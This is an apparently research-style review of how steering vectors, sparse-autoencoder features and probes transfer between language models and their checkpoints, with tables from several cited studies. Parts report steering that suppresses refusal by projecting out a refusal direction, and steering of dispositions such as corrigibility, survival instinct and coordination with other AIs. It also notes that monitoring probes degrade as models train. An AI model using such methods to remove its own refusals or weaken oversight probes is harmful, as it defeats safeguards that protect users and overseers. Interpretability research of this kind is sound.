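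Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 500 million tokens and found that most decoder directions had hardly turned after 5% of the training steps. Explained variance had reached 0.80 by then, and its final value was 0.86. In another experiment, they forced every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and explained variance fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. An SAE with many more directions than dimensions can rebuild activations fairly well from nearly random directions. McCann's Pythia SAEs were trained on only 65,536 tokens, so their decoder directions are more likely to have stayed near their random starting points.

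SAEs with different starting weights agree much less. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), two SAEs trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different seeds, shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. SAEs from two different models probably agree no more closely than SAEs from one model. The comparison with McCann's SAEs is imperfect because those used ReLU activations and an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found greater agreement among SAEs of that type.

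The conjecture also has to explain why only 62% of features in the last Pythia layer had a match. Perhaps training moved the decoder further in that layer. Repeating the experiment with a different seed for each SAE would show whether shared starting weights are the explanation. If they are, the average cosine before rotation should fall from above 0.9 to about 0.16.

Rotating the dictionaries might then recover only some of the matches. Kurochkin (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that many individual SAE features do not recur when the SAE is retrained, but the subspaces containing them do. A rotation could align such a subspace correctly even if the two SAEs had divided it into different features. This does not affect the failure and recovery of SAE reconstruction, which follow from the activations rather than from a comparison of decoders.

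### Drift during training

A model's coordinates can also change as it trains. McCann compared layer 3 of one Pythia seed after 3,000 training steps with the same layer after 143,000. An SAE from one checkpoint scored 0.91 on that checkpoint's activations and −0.86 on the other's. A rotation raised the second score to 0.73.

The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, about half the value between seeds, and McCann concludes that drift covers about half of the space of rotations. The average cosine between a direction in the early model and its image in the final one is easier to interpret. By the formula above, the trace is (1,024 − 16.81²)/2, or about 371, and dividing by 512 gives an average cosine of 0.72, compared with almost exactly 0 between seeds. A steering vector copied from the early checkpoint would probably keep some of its effect, although a particular vector could have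 moved much more or less than the average.

The score after rotation is lower than any McCann reports between fully trained Pythia seeds. This may be because a model 2% of the way through training has not yet learned the same arrangement of concepts, and a rotation can change only the arrangement's orientation. However, this is a single comparison of two checkpoints at one layer, and McCann calls it the "most dubious part" of the study.

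The distance can be misleading, as it was for the bracket models. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000, it was 10.4 at the input embedding and about 3 in late layers, which correspond to average cosines of 0.16 and 0.93. McCann infers that drift is concentrated at the input, but an SAE from one checkpoint scored at least 0.90 on the other's activations without first being rotated to match them, even at the input, so the activations cannot have turned very far.

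A more likely explanation, also worked out for this report, is that most of the rotation at the input is arbitrary. The embedding combines nine symbols with a six-dimensional position code, so the activations span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. If the fit had left those 15 unchanged and rotated the other 49 at random, the distance would be about 9.9, close to the observed value.

Rotation accounts for only part of the drift in activations during training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes on small models fell to nearly chance accuracy after the models were trained for 1,500 more steps. An affine map fitted on paired activations, without labels, restored the probes' original accuracy in all nine cases. The rotation in this map recovered about half of the lost accuracy on its own, and full recovery also required a non-rotational change in 16 to 64 dimensions. These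 results concern probes, and the same map may convert steering vectors with lower or higher accuracy. They suggest that a monitor or steering vector made during training needs regular updating, and that a rotation may not be enough.

### Base and fine-tuned versions of one model

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on instructions and preferences. This post-training starts from the base model's weights and is short compared with the original training, so the coordinates of the activation space should change little.

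An early test by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), supports this expectation. They trained SAEs on middle layers of base and chat models and swapped them without any rotation. When they replaced activations in Mistral-7B's chat model with reconstructions from the base model's SAE, the prediction loss was 1.80, compared with 1.78 for the chat model's own SAE. Explained variance fell more, from 69% to 61%. Results were similar for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

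The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during post-training. In every model, it also failed on activations with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the token that marks the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues left these activations out of their main comparison. Further training on 5 million tokens largely repaired the Mistral SAE, which had originally been trained on 800 million.

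In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used a vector from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to steer two post-trained versions. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the other had only gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. They computed the difference between the base model's mean activations on true and false statements, then added it to the post-trained models without rotating it, aiming to make them judge true statements false and false ones true. They computed the vector on five sets of statements and measured its effect on a sixth, repeating this so that each set was used once for testing.

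The base model's vector worked about as well as the native one. In the Instruct model, its effect on statements about cities was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, compared with 0.88 for the native vector. Across the six sets, retention was between 0.96 and 1.06 in the Instruct model and between 1.01 and 1.03 in the SFT model. The vector transferred almost perfectly without any alignment, so a rotation could improve the results very little.

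The vector for refusing harmful requests behaved quite differently. Du and colleagues added it to the activations on harmless prompts to cause refusals, and projected it out of the activations on harmful prompts to prevent them. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Target model and prompts | No steering | Native vector | SFT model's vector | Base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
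| SFT, harmless, vector added | 1 | 100 | – | 85 |
| Instruct, harmless, vector added | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |
| SFT, harmful, vector removed | 99 | 79 | – | 99 |
| Instruct, harmful, vector removed | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |

Adding the base model's vector caused many refusals in the SFT model but almost none in the Instruct model, and removing it prevented hardly any refusals in either. The vector was not strong even in the base model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, but removing it lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%.

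The SFT model's vector transferred to the Instruct model much better. Two different organisations fine-tuned these models separately from the same base. This shared origin apparently kept their coordinates close enough for a vector that became effective only during fine-tuning to transfer without rotation, at least for causing refusals.

Supervised fine-tuning may also be the stage of post-training that changes a model the most. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probes OLMo-2-7B at successive training stages for information that the model has to track within a prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.79 in the base model to 0.95 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level through preference training and reinforcement learning. Recall failures in 400 trials similarly fell from 194 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 48 after the later stages.

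A difference in coordinates is unlikely to explain why the refusal vector failed. The truthfulness vector transferred to the Instruct model intact, so a rotation fitted on general text would probably be close to the identity and would barely change the base model's refusal vector. The model's representation of refusal seems to have changed, so steering refusal requires a vector computed after that change.

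## Steering other language models with a rotated vector

A steering vector could be copied unchanged from the base version of Llama to its fine-tuned versions, but not between models from different families, because they differ in training data, tokenizer, depth and usually width. Most of the direct evidence on whether rotating the vector is enough comes from two studies. One translates the labelled features of an SAE into steering vectors for other models, and the other rotates J-lens vectors. Both compare the results with the target model's own vectors.

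### Translating labelled features

To steer a new model toward a topic, researchers normally need contrasting texts about the topic, or an SAE for that model with a label on each feature. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) instead reuses one labelled SAE for many models. This "Concept Atlas" is an open SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature has an automatically generated description, such as "Chess-related terminology and figures."

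They ran Gemma and each target model on the same 500,000 text samples, mostly single sentences, from the Pile, a public text collection. The targets were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Because the tokenizers differ, they kept only the highest value that each coordinate reached anywhere in a sample. This gives a matrix A_c of atlas features and a matrix A_s of target activations, with one row per sample. After scaling each row to length 1, they fitted the matrix T that minimises

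‖A_s − A_cTᵀ‖², subject to TTᵀ = I.

Each column of T is the target's direction for one atlas feature. To make a steering vector, one writes a concept query q, which has a 1 for every relevant feature and a 0 for all others, and computes

s = Tq/‖q‖.

Apart from its length, s is the sum of the columns for the chosen features. Puri and colleagues add it to an activation h and then restore the activation's original length:

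h' = (h + λs) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + λs‖.

Raising λ turns the activation toward s without making it longer. The instruction-tuned Llama, steered at five layers with a query made of two London features, began a joke with "Why did the Londoner bring a ladder to the party?"

The map T is not a rotation between two residual streams. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, and the atlas has about four times as many dimensions as Llama's residual stream, which has 4,096. The rows of T have length 1, so its squared entries add up to 4,096. T has about 16,000 columns, one for each feature, so their average squared length is about a quarter. The columns also cannot all be at right angles to each other in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Good steering with T would show that an orthogonal constraint helps to translate between models, which is a weaker claim than that Gemma and Llama differ by a rotation.

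### Faithfulness compared with native vectors

Puri and colleagues steered toward ten topics, such as gardening and video games, with queries of 4 to 34 features. At each strength, the target continued 32 short openings for 50 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each continuation expressed the topic. If r₀ is the share that did so without steering and r_λ the share at strength λ, faithfulness is

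f = 100 × max over λ of (r_λ − r₀)/(1 − r₀).

Faithfulness is the percentage of the possible improvement that steering achieves at the best strength. If 5% of the unsteered texts and 43% of the steered ones are about gardening, steering achieves 38 of the possible 95 percentage points, so faithfulness is 40.

The measure is lenient. Each score is the best result from ten steering strengths, chosen on the same texts that are scored, which helps even random directions score between 1 and 7. The measure also doesn't require fluent text. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini include a scored example in which "Paris, Texas, USA" followed by a long run of years counts as a text about Paris.

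Puri and colleagues compared Procrustes with four other ways of filling in T:

- Covariance uses the products of centred atlas features and target coordinates, summed over the samples.
- Correlation also divides each feature and each coordinate by its standard deviation.
- Linear regression is ordinary least squares, without a penalty on large coefficients.
- Semantic Lens averages the atlas features over the samples that most strongly activate each target coordinate.

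For the comparison with native steering, GPT-4o-mini wrote 136 to 171 texts on each topic. The native vector was Llama's mean activation at the last token of the texts on one topic, minus the mean for the other nine topics. The same difference was also computed in the atlas and translated with each map. The table gives the faithfulness in the instruction-tuned Llama, with averages calculated from the published figures.

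| Layer | Native | Procrustes | Correlation | Covariance | Semantic Lens | Regression | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

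Procrustes was the best map at every layer. The vectors it translated trailed the native ones by 5.6 points on average, a retention of 0.85. Retention was lowest at layer 19 (0.72), where native steering worked best. The translated vectors did better than the native ones only at layer 3, where neither had much effect. Some of the variation between layers may be noise, since there were ten topics and no published error bars.

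With queries built from labelled features instead of texts, Procrustes scored 24 in GPT-2, 25 in Qwen 2.5 3B and between 27 and 55 at single layers of Llama. At layer 12, it scored 37, below correlation at 41 and covariance at 40. Steering at all five layers at once raised Procrustes to 85 and correlation to 48.

### Building a J-lens vector

The vectors that Murphy and Brostow rotated come from the model's weights and some ordinary text, without labels or contrasting examples. Each word t has an unembedding vector u_t, which they first multiply by the learned gain of the last normalisation. The inner product of u_t with the final activation then gives the word's score, up to a scale set by that normalisation. Steering at an earlier layer requires knowing which direction at that layer would raise the score.

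The Jacobian answers this for small pushes. It is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final activation per unit change in coordinate j at layer ℓ. Because it differs from text to text, Murphy and Brostow averaged it over 256 passages of Wikipedia text for most models. A push at position p can also affect later positions, so they added up the effects on all of them:

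J_ℓ = average over texts and positions p of Σ ∂h_{L,p′}/∂h_{ℓ,p}, summed over p′ ≥ p.

Here h_{ℓ,p} is the activation at layer ℓ and position p, and L is the last layer. The J-lens vector is then

v_t = J_ℓᵀu_t.

Suppose a model of width 2 has u_dog = (0, 2), so only the second coordinate of the final activation affects the score of "dog". The later layers keep both coordinates and add half of the first to the second, so J_ℓ = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]] and v_dog = (1, 2). A push of 0.1 along the first coordinate raises the score of "dog" by 0.1, even though u_dog is zero in that coordinate, because the later layers add half of the push to the second.

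Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the technique in 2026 to study Claude models. It suits Procrustes alignment because every word in the vocabulary gets a vector, so two models that share thousands of words have thousands of matched pairs. The vectors also steer the models they come from well. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's vector at mid-depth made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, this worked for only 52% of words at mid-depth, but for 99% when the vectors were added at a later layer.

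### Agreement before any map

Murphy and Brostow first checked whether J-lens vectors are arranged similarly in different model families. They took 23 base models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters, and 1,456 words that are single tokens in all five tokenizers. For each of the 207 pairs of models from different families, they used CKA to compare the cosines between the words' vectors. The average CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

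Much of this agreement exists without the trained layers. The unembedding vectors alone had a CKA of 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow reset the layers of ten models to random weights but kept the trained unembedding, CKA was still 0.57, because the residual stream carries a push to the output even if the layers do nothing useful. The trained layers therefore add about 0.2 to the CKA. Word statistics explain little of the rest, since CKA was still 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed the part of each model's table of cosines that word co-occurrence counts could predict.

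Similarity between models increased with size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. CKA was higher, at 0.91, when Murphy and Brostow weighted each direction by how much the model's activations vary along it on real text. Two models apparently differ most in directions along which their activations vary little, but a steering vector might still point in those directions.

### Side effects of a rotated vector

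Murphy and Brostow tested steering on 17 of these models, in four size groups from about 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, with each model in a pair serving once as the source and once as the target, which gave 56 combinations. For each combination, they fitted a rotation on the 6,000 words mentioned earlier, then added the rotated vectors of the 300 test words to the target's activations on 16 prompts, at a strength of 1.

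They then recorded how the push changed the log-probability of 2,499 other words. Some words rise or fall whatever the push, so they subtracted each word's average change over all pushes, and also each push's average change over all words. They compared the remaining profile of side effects with that of the target's native vector by rank correlation, which is 1 if the other words are in the same order in both profiles.

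| Map | Mid-depth | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation from shuffled pairs | about 0 | about 0 |

A single rotation thus reproduces most of a native vector's side effects for words that were not used to fit the rotation. Murphy and Brostow summarise this as recovering 92% of the best linear map's steering capability. That figure is a ratio of two rank correlations. It does not measure how much of the native vector's effect the rotation retains, because it compares the rotation with the ridge map and ignores how strong the effects are.

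The same method works on ordinary activations, which are closer to what researchers usually use to make steering vectors. Murphy and Brostow averaged each word's activation over text snippets that ended in the word, fitted a rotation on these averages, and steered with the rotated average of a new word. The side effects of this steering correlated at 0.81 with those of steering with the target's own average, versus 0.89 for a ridge map. Rotated activations therefore transfer between language models at least as well as rotated J-lens vectors, and computing them requires no gradients.

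J-lens vectors from different model families only roughly meet the Gram-matrix condition for a rotation. When two models were each steered with their own J-lens vectors, the side effects correlated between models at 0.44 to 0.51. When each was steered with its own average activations, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.68. Some of the mismatch between rotated and native vectors may come from differences between the models in the relations among words, which no rotation can fix.

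### Success at the intended word

The correlation between the side effects of a native vector and a transferred one does not measure whether the transferred vector has the intended effect. Suppose the native vector for "dog" raises "dog" by 10, "puppy" by 4, "wolf" by 3 and "carburetor" by 0. A transferred vector that raises them by 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0 has perfectly correlated side effects but only a tenth of the intended effect. Another that raises them by 10, 1, 2 and 3 has the full intended effect, but it reverses the order of the other three words, so the rank correlation of the side effects is −1.

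Despite its side effects, the rotated vector usually made the intended word the most likely of 2,500 candidates. At mid-depth, it did so in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the ridge map and 98.2% for the native vector. In late layers, its success rate was between 96.9% and 99.5%, depending on the size of the models, compared with 95.2% for the native vector. It also matched or beat the ridge map there in 49 of the 56 combinations. A transferred vector can beat the native one because a J-lens vector is the steepest direction only for very small pushes.

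These rates are close to the maximum, so they can't distinguish the methods well. In late layers, the rotated vector raised the log-probability of its word by 17.6 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 44 million, and the ridge map had the same effect. Steering this strong can succeed even when the vector's direction is considerably off. Weaker steering might show a larger difference between rotated and native vectors, and would be closer to what one would use to keep the model's text fluent.

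### Whitening, rotating and recolouring

The ridge map's advantage on side effects could come from any distortion that a rotation cannot express. Murphy and Brostow narrowed this down with the whitening method described earlier, which ends by restoring the target's own variances (recolouring). With vectors as rows, the transferred vector is

v_B = v_A C_A^(−1/2) R C_B^(1/2),

where C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the fitting vectors in each model. They mix each matrix with a multiple of the identity, to avoid dividing by very small variances, and choose the proportions on words held out from the fit. If the identity gets all the weight, the method reduces to a plain rotation.

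Only the rotation in this map depends on how the words are paired, yet the map closed more than four-fifths of the gap between plain rotation and ridge at both depths. Most of the ridge map's advantage over plain rotation therefore seems to come from correcting for unequal variances, which one can measure in each model separately.

A simple case shows how the maps differ. Suppose that each direction in the source corresponds to one direction in the target, and that different directions are uncorrelated. Let a and b be the standard deviations along a matched pair of directions, and r the correlation between the two models. Each map then multiplies that component of a steering vector by a single number:

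| Map | Multiplier | a = 10, b = 10, r = 0.9 | a = 0.5, b = 2, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | rab | 90 | 0.5 |
| Rotation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression without a penalty | rb/a | 0.9 | 2 |
| Whitening, rotating and recolouring | b/a | 1 | 4 |

The covariance map almost erases the second direction relative to the first, because both models vary so little along it. Regression amplifies it, which is risky in directions where the source hardly varies. With a = 0.01 and b = 2, a chance correlation of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 10, so noise in the fitting data can dominate the transferred vector. Full whitening has the same weakness, which is why Murphy and Brostow limit it.

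A ridge penalty of size k changes the regression multiplier to rab/(a² + k). With k = 1, the multiplier for the first direction stays at 0.89, and the multiplier for the second drops from 2 to 0.4. As k grows, the ridge map becomes proportional to the covariance map, which pairs the same directions as the Procrustes rotation but weights them unequally.

### Why regression loses in one study and wins in the other

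Regression was nearly useless in the Atlas experiments, with an average faithfulness of 4.6 against 2.5 for random directions, but it had fewer side effects than the rotation in Murphy and Brostow's experiments. The most important difference is probably the regression penalty, which Murphy and Brostow chose by cross-validation and Puri and colleagues left out.

Puri and colleagues also tested whether a translated query could find the coordinate in Llama's layer 19 that responds to a given concept. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct coordinate's rank, so always ranking it first gives 1. With 10,000 samples, regression and Procrustes both scored 0.85. With 500,000, Procrustes rose to 0.97 but regression fell to 0.03, close to the chance level of 0.015.

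Puri and colleagues do not explain why the method, oddly, gets so much worse with more data. Rare SAE features are a plausible cause. With 10,000 samples there are fewer samples than features, so many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Standard software picks the set with the smallest norm, which acts like a mild penalty and gives features that never fire a coefficient of zero. As the number of samples grows, more rare features fire a few times each. These features vary very little, so regression gives them large and unreliable coefficients, as it does for the directions with small a above. J-lens vectors are dense, so they don't raise this particular problem.

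Two details of the Atlas method also favour Procrustes. Puri and colleagues mention scaling activations to equal length only for Procrustes. They also divide each row of T by its length before computing a steering vector. This changes nothing in a Procrustes map, whose rows already have length 1. With a regression map, the division rescales every coordinate of the vector, and a row with large coefficients for rare features contributes almost nothing.

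The studies also measure different things. Puri and colleagues measured faithfulness, which depends on the intended topic, but did not measure side effects. Murphy and Brostow's rotation did as well as their ridge map or better on the intended word in most cases, but the ridge map was clearly better at limiting side effects. The two studies therefore agree that a rotation is at least competitive on intended effects. Zhou and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Their affine map predicted sentence activations more accurately than a rotation but retrieved fewer translations.

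In a third comparison, a rotation transferred representations of genes between language models about as well as a ridge map did. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (Fatehi, 2026) inserted the transferred representations by replacing the target model's activations at placeholder tokens, then tested whether the model could answer questions about the gene. Replacing an activation isn't the same as adding a steering vector, but the result also suggests that a well-tuned linear map has little advantage over a rotation when transfer is judged by its intended effect.

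### From words and topics to behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns what a model talks about. Gardening and "dog" are easy targets because the model only has to use certain words, but safety researchers are usually more interested in dispositions such as honesty or refusal. Murphy and Brostow's main tests also used only base models and single-token words. The largest models in their steering test between language models had about 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. The native comparison for the Atlas covers only one model and uses a single SAE as the source.

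Murphy and Brostow ran one direct test on behaviour. They computed vectors for seven character traits in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. Each vector was a difference between activations averaged over the model's replies. They fitted rotations on the activations of 6,000 isolated words, excluding the trait names and related words, then applied these rotations to the trait vectors for all 12 pairings of source and target model.

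The rotated vectors moved every testable trait in the same direction as the native vectors did, and on average retained 0.57 of the native effect (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). This is strong evidence that the transfer is not limited to vocabulary, because the rotation was fitted without any replies or information about the traits. Murphy and Brostow report neither a shuffled control nor a ridge map for this test, so it's unclear how much of the lost effect another linear map would preserve.

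The choice of fitting data may explain part of the loss. Isolated words vary mainly in meaning, while replies that differ in character may also vary in tone and attitude, along directions where a fit on words is unreliable. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that ridge maps fitted on ordinary questions transferred 54% of the native refusal effect, and essentially all of it once unlabelled harmful and harmless requests were added to the fitting data. Refitting Murphy and Brostow's rotations on a mixture of words and conversations would test whether broader fitting data also improves transfer by rotation.

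Other studies of behavioural vectors have either used a different kind of map or not tested steering. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes transferring vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour from Llama to Qwen through a learned dictionary shared by the two models. Sadeghi and Becker rotated truthfulness and sentiment vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma but tested them only as probes. In 10 of 12 combinations, the rotated probes kept between 80% and 95% of the native probe's accuracy above chance. The other two, both for sentiment in Gemma, kept 57% and 76%.

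## Experiments with linear and nonlinear maps

Most attempts to transfer behavioural vectors between models have used maps that can do more than rotate. These maps can correct differences that a rotation cannot, but they can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with shared geometry. The text used to fit the map mostly determines how much a good result proves.

### What each relaxation allows

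With activations as rows, the maps in this section change an activation h and a steering vector v as follows:

| Map | Activation becomes | Steering vector becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | hR | vR |
| Linear | hW | vW |
| Affine | hW + b | vW |
| Nonlinear | f(h) | f(h + v) − f(h), which depends on h |

Any matrix W can be decomposed into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation (the singular value decomposition). At a width of 4,096, a linear map has 16.8 million free parameters, only about twice as many as a rotation. The stretch factors are a greater risk than the extra parameters because they have no upper limit, so a badly fitted linear map can greatly lengthen a vector, while a rotation always preserves its length.

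Like centring, the offset b in an affine map helps the fit but has no direct effect on a steering vector.

Under a nonlinear map, the shift produced by a steering vector can depend on the activation to which it is added, so the vector no longer has a single image. Suppose a map f replaces a negative first coordinate with zero and changes nothing else. The vector (2, 0) moves the activation (1, 0) to (3, 0), and f preserves this shift. The same vector moves (−3, 0) to (−1, 0), but f sends both of these points to (0, 0), so the shift vanishes. To transfer a steering vector through such a map, one has to map each activation with and without the vector added and take the difference.

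A map can also combine several layers of the source model to predict one layer of the target model. This avoids assuming that each layer in one model has a single counterpart in the other.

### Linear maps fitted on the concept's own texts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts among the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix T by ordinary least squares, without an offset or penalty. In the main experiment, they fitted it on the same contrasting texts that produced the steering vector.

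Seven of the concepts were multiple-choice behaviours such as corrigibility and sycophancy, and for these the transferred vectors worked almost exactly as well as the native ones. In Llama 2, the native corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 64% to 91%, and so did the vectors from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. In all 42 comparisons, the transferred vector's result was within 2.1 percentage points of the native vector's.

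Such close agreement is possible even if the models share no geometry. The argument is worked out here and does not come from the paper. Let X and Y hold the source's and target's activations on the contrasting texts. Let a be a column with 1/N for each of the N texts that show the concept and −1/N for each of the N that do not. The source's mean difference is aᵀX, and the target's is aᵀY. If there are fewer texts than source dimensions and the activations are linearly independent, least squares fits them perfectly, so XT = Y. Then

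aᵀXT = aᵀY,

and the transferred vector is exactly the native one, whatever the source's activations were.

For example, suppose a polite and a rude text have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the source and (5, 2) and (1, 2) in the target. The fit gives T = [[5, 2], [1, 2]], which sends the source difference (1, −1) to the target difference (4, 0). With any other pair of source activations, the fit would still send their difference to (4, 0), as long as neither activation is a multiple of the other.

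This can happen even with more texts than dimensions. The least-squares errors, Y − XT, are perpendicular to every column of X. If a linear probe on the source reproduces the labels exactly (Xw = a for some w), the errors are also perpendicular to a, so aᵀXT = aᵀY again. The source activations then only need to separate the two classes of text, because the fit supplies the target's direction.

The published results differ from the native ones, so the fit may have been inexact, perhaps because of rounding or because the software discarded very small singular values. Still, the main experiment is weak evidence that the models represent these concepts the same way.

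The same problem affects a test of transfer from a small model to a large one. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B had only a moderate effect in that model, but after being mapped to Qwen2 7B, it had nearly as strong an effect as that model's own vector. Huang and colleagues conclude that small models' vectors can control larger models. But they fitted this map on texts about harmfulness too, so the fit could have supplied the large model's own vector.

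### Reusing a map for other concepts

A better test uses a map fitted on texts for a different concept. The table compares the two kinds of map, using averages calculated from the published results across all three targets and both sources for each target. The first four rows give the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the last two give GPT-4o mini's ratings out of 10.

| Concept | No steering | Native vector | Map fitted on same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
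|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 20% | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| Corrigibility | 67% | 85% | 86% | 80% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 62% | 77% | 77% | 73% |
| Survival instinct | 45% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Happiness | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

Multiple-choice behaviours kept much of their effect. In the nine combinations of behaviour and target where the native vector changed the probability by at least 10 points, retention averaged 0.99 with the concept's own map. With another concept's map, it averaged 0.76 and ranged from −0.15 to 1.16. Fear lost most of its effect, and harmfulness weakened considerably.

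A shared format may explain why multiple-choice behaviours did better. Every text in those datasets ends with an answer letter, and the researchers take the activation there, so the activations used to fit a map on one dataset are much like those in the others. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about the same seven behaviours. With another concept's map, 16 of the 42 vectors moved the rating in the wrong direction, compared with 6 with the concept's own map.

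Huang and colleagues also tested matrices with random entries, which drove the multiple-choice probabilities toward 50%, as if the model were guessing. For coordination with other AIs in Qwen2, the probability rose from 9% to about 50%, although the native vector raised it to only 11%. A rise in probability alone therefore does not show that a vector carries the concept. A shuffled control scaled to the same length would have been more informative.

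### Maps fitted on token embeddings

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fit a linear map between two models' unembedding vectors, using 100,000 tokens that both models share. Their method, Emb2Emb, then applies this map to steering vectors from the middle layers. The fit requires no concept texts or activations, but it does require a common tokenizer, so they tested the method only within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families.

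They first computed the cosines between 20,000 tokens within each model and compared them across each pair of models. The cosines correlated strongly within most model families, but less so in Gemma 2. In the larger Llama models, which use separate matrices for input and output, the correlation appeared only in the output vectors.

Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors for the same seven multiple-choice behaviours from Llama 3 1B and 3B to 8B. As the steering strength changed, the transferred vectors mostly produced response curves similar to those of the native vectors. Vectors against toxic language also transferred between GPT-2 models in most cases. Lee and colleagues do not report retention, but they did look at which tokens lay closest to a transferred vector. The vector for preferring immediate rewards, mapped from Llama 3 8B to 3B, was close to "simpler" and "immediate".

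This success is somewhat surprising in theory, because unembedding vectors change coordinates as probes do. If the models differ by a stretch, a map fitted on these vectors is wrong for displacements such as steering vectors. In the earlier stretched example, the error would be 53 degrees. Emb2Emb also assumes that a map fitted at the output works in the middle layers. Its results suggest that neither error is severe within these families, or that the multiple-choice tests are insensitive to both.

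### Affine maps fitted on web text

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between pairs of models using activations from general web text. The models in each pair came from the same family: Pythia 70m and 160m, GPT-2 small and medium, or Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They chose a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer in the larger model whose main directions of variation correlated best with those of the chosen layer.

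They trained two affine maps together, one up to the larger model and one back down. The loss combined the error of each map with a penalty for failing to return an activation to its starting point after a round trip. With P↑ and P↓ for the two matrices, a steering vector v and a probe w from the smaller model become

v′ = vP↑ and w′ = wP↓ᵀ.

This follows the separate conversion rules for displacements and probes. The round-trip penalty encourages the two matrices to be approximate inverses, as those rules require.

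To test the maps on behaviour, Chen and colleagues steered the Gemma models to answer English prompts in 20 other languages. Each steering vector was the mean difference between tokens in the target language and English tokens in parallel sentences. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language, and the averages cover all 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
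|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

From 9B to 2B, average retention was 0.54, but few languages were close to this average. German and French kept nearly all of the effect, while Czech and Hungarian lost nearly all of it.

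For the 9B model, the native vectors almost never worked in nine languages, including French, Italian and Portuguese. These nine are consecutive (from "fr" to "ro") in the published table, which is sorted by two-letter language code, so a technical fault in those runs seems more likely than a real difference between languages. In the other 11 languages, the native vectors succeeded in 54% of cases and the transferred ones in 18%, about a third as often.

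Languages that were more common in the web text transferred better. The 9B model's own vector produced Greek in 87% of answers, so that model has a usable direction for Greek, and the poor transfer can't be explained by both models representing rarer languages less well. The map from 2B did not recover this direction, plausibly because the fitting text contained very little Greek, which left the map poorly determined along it.

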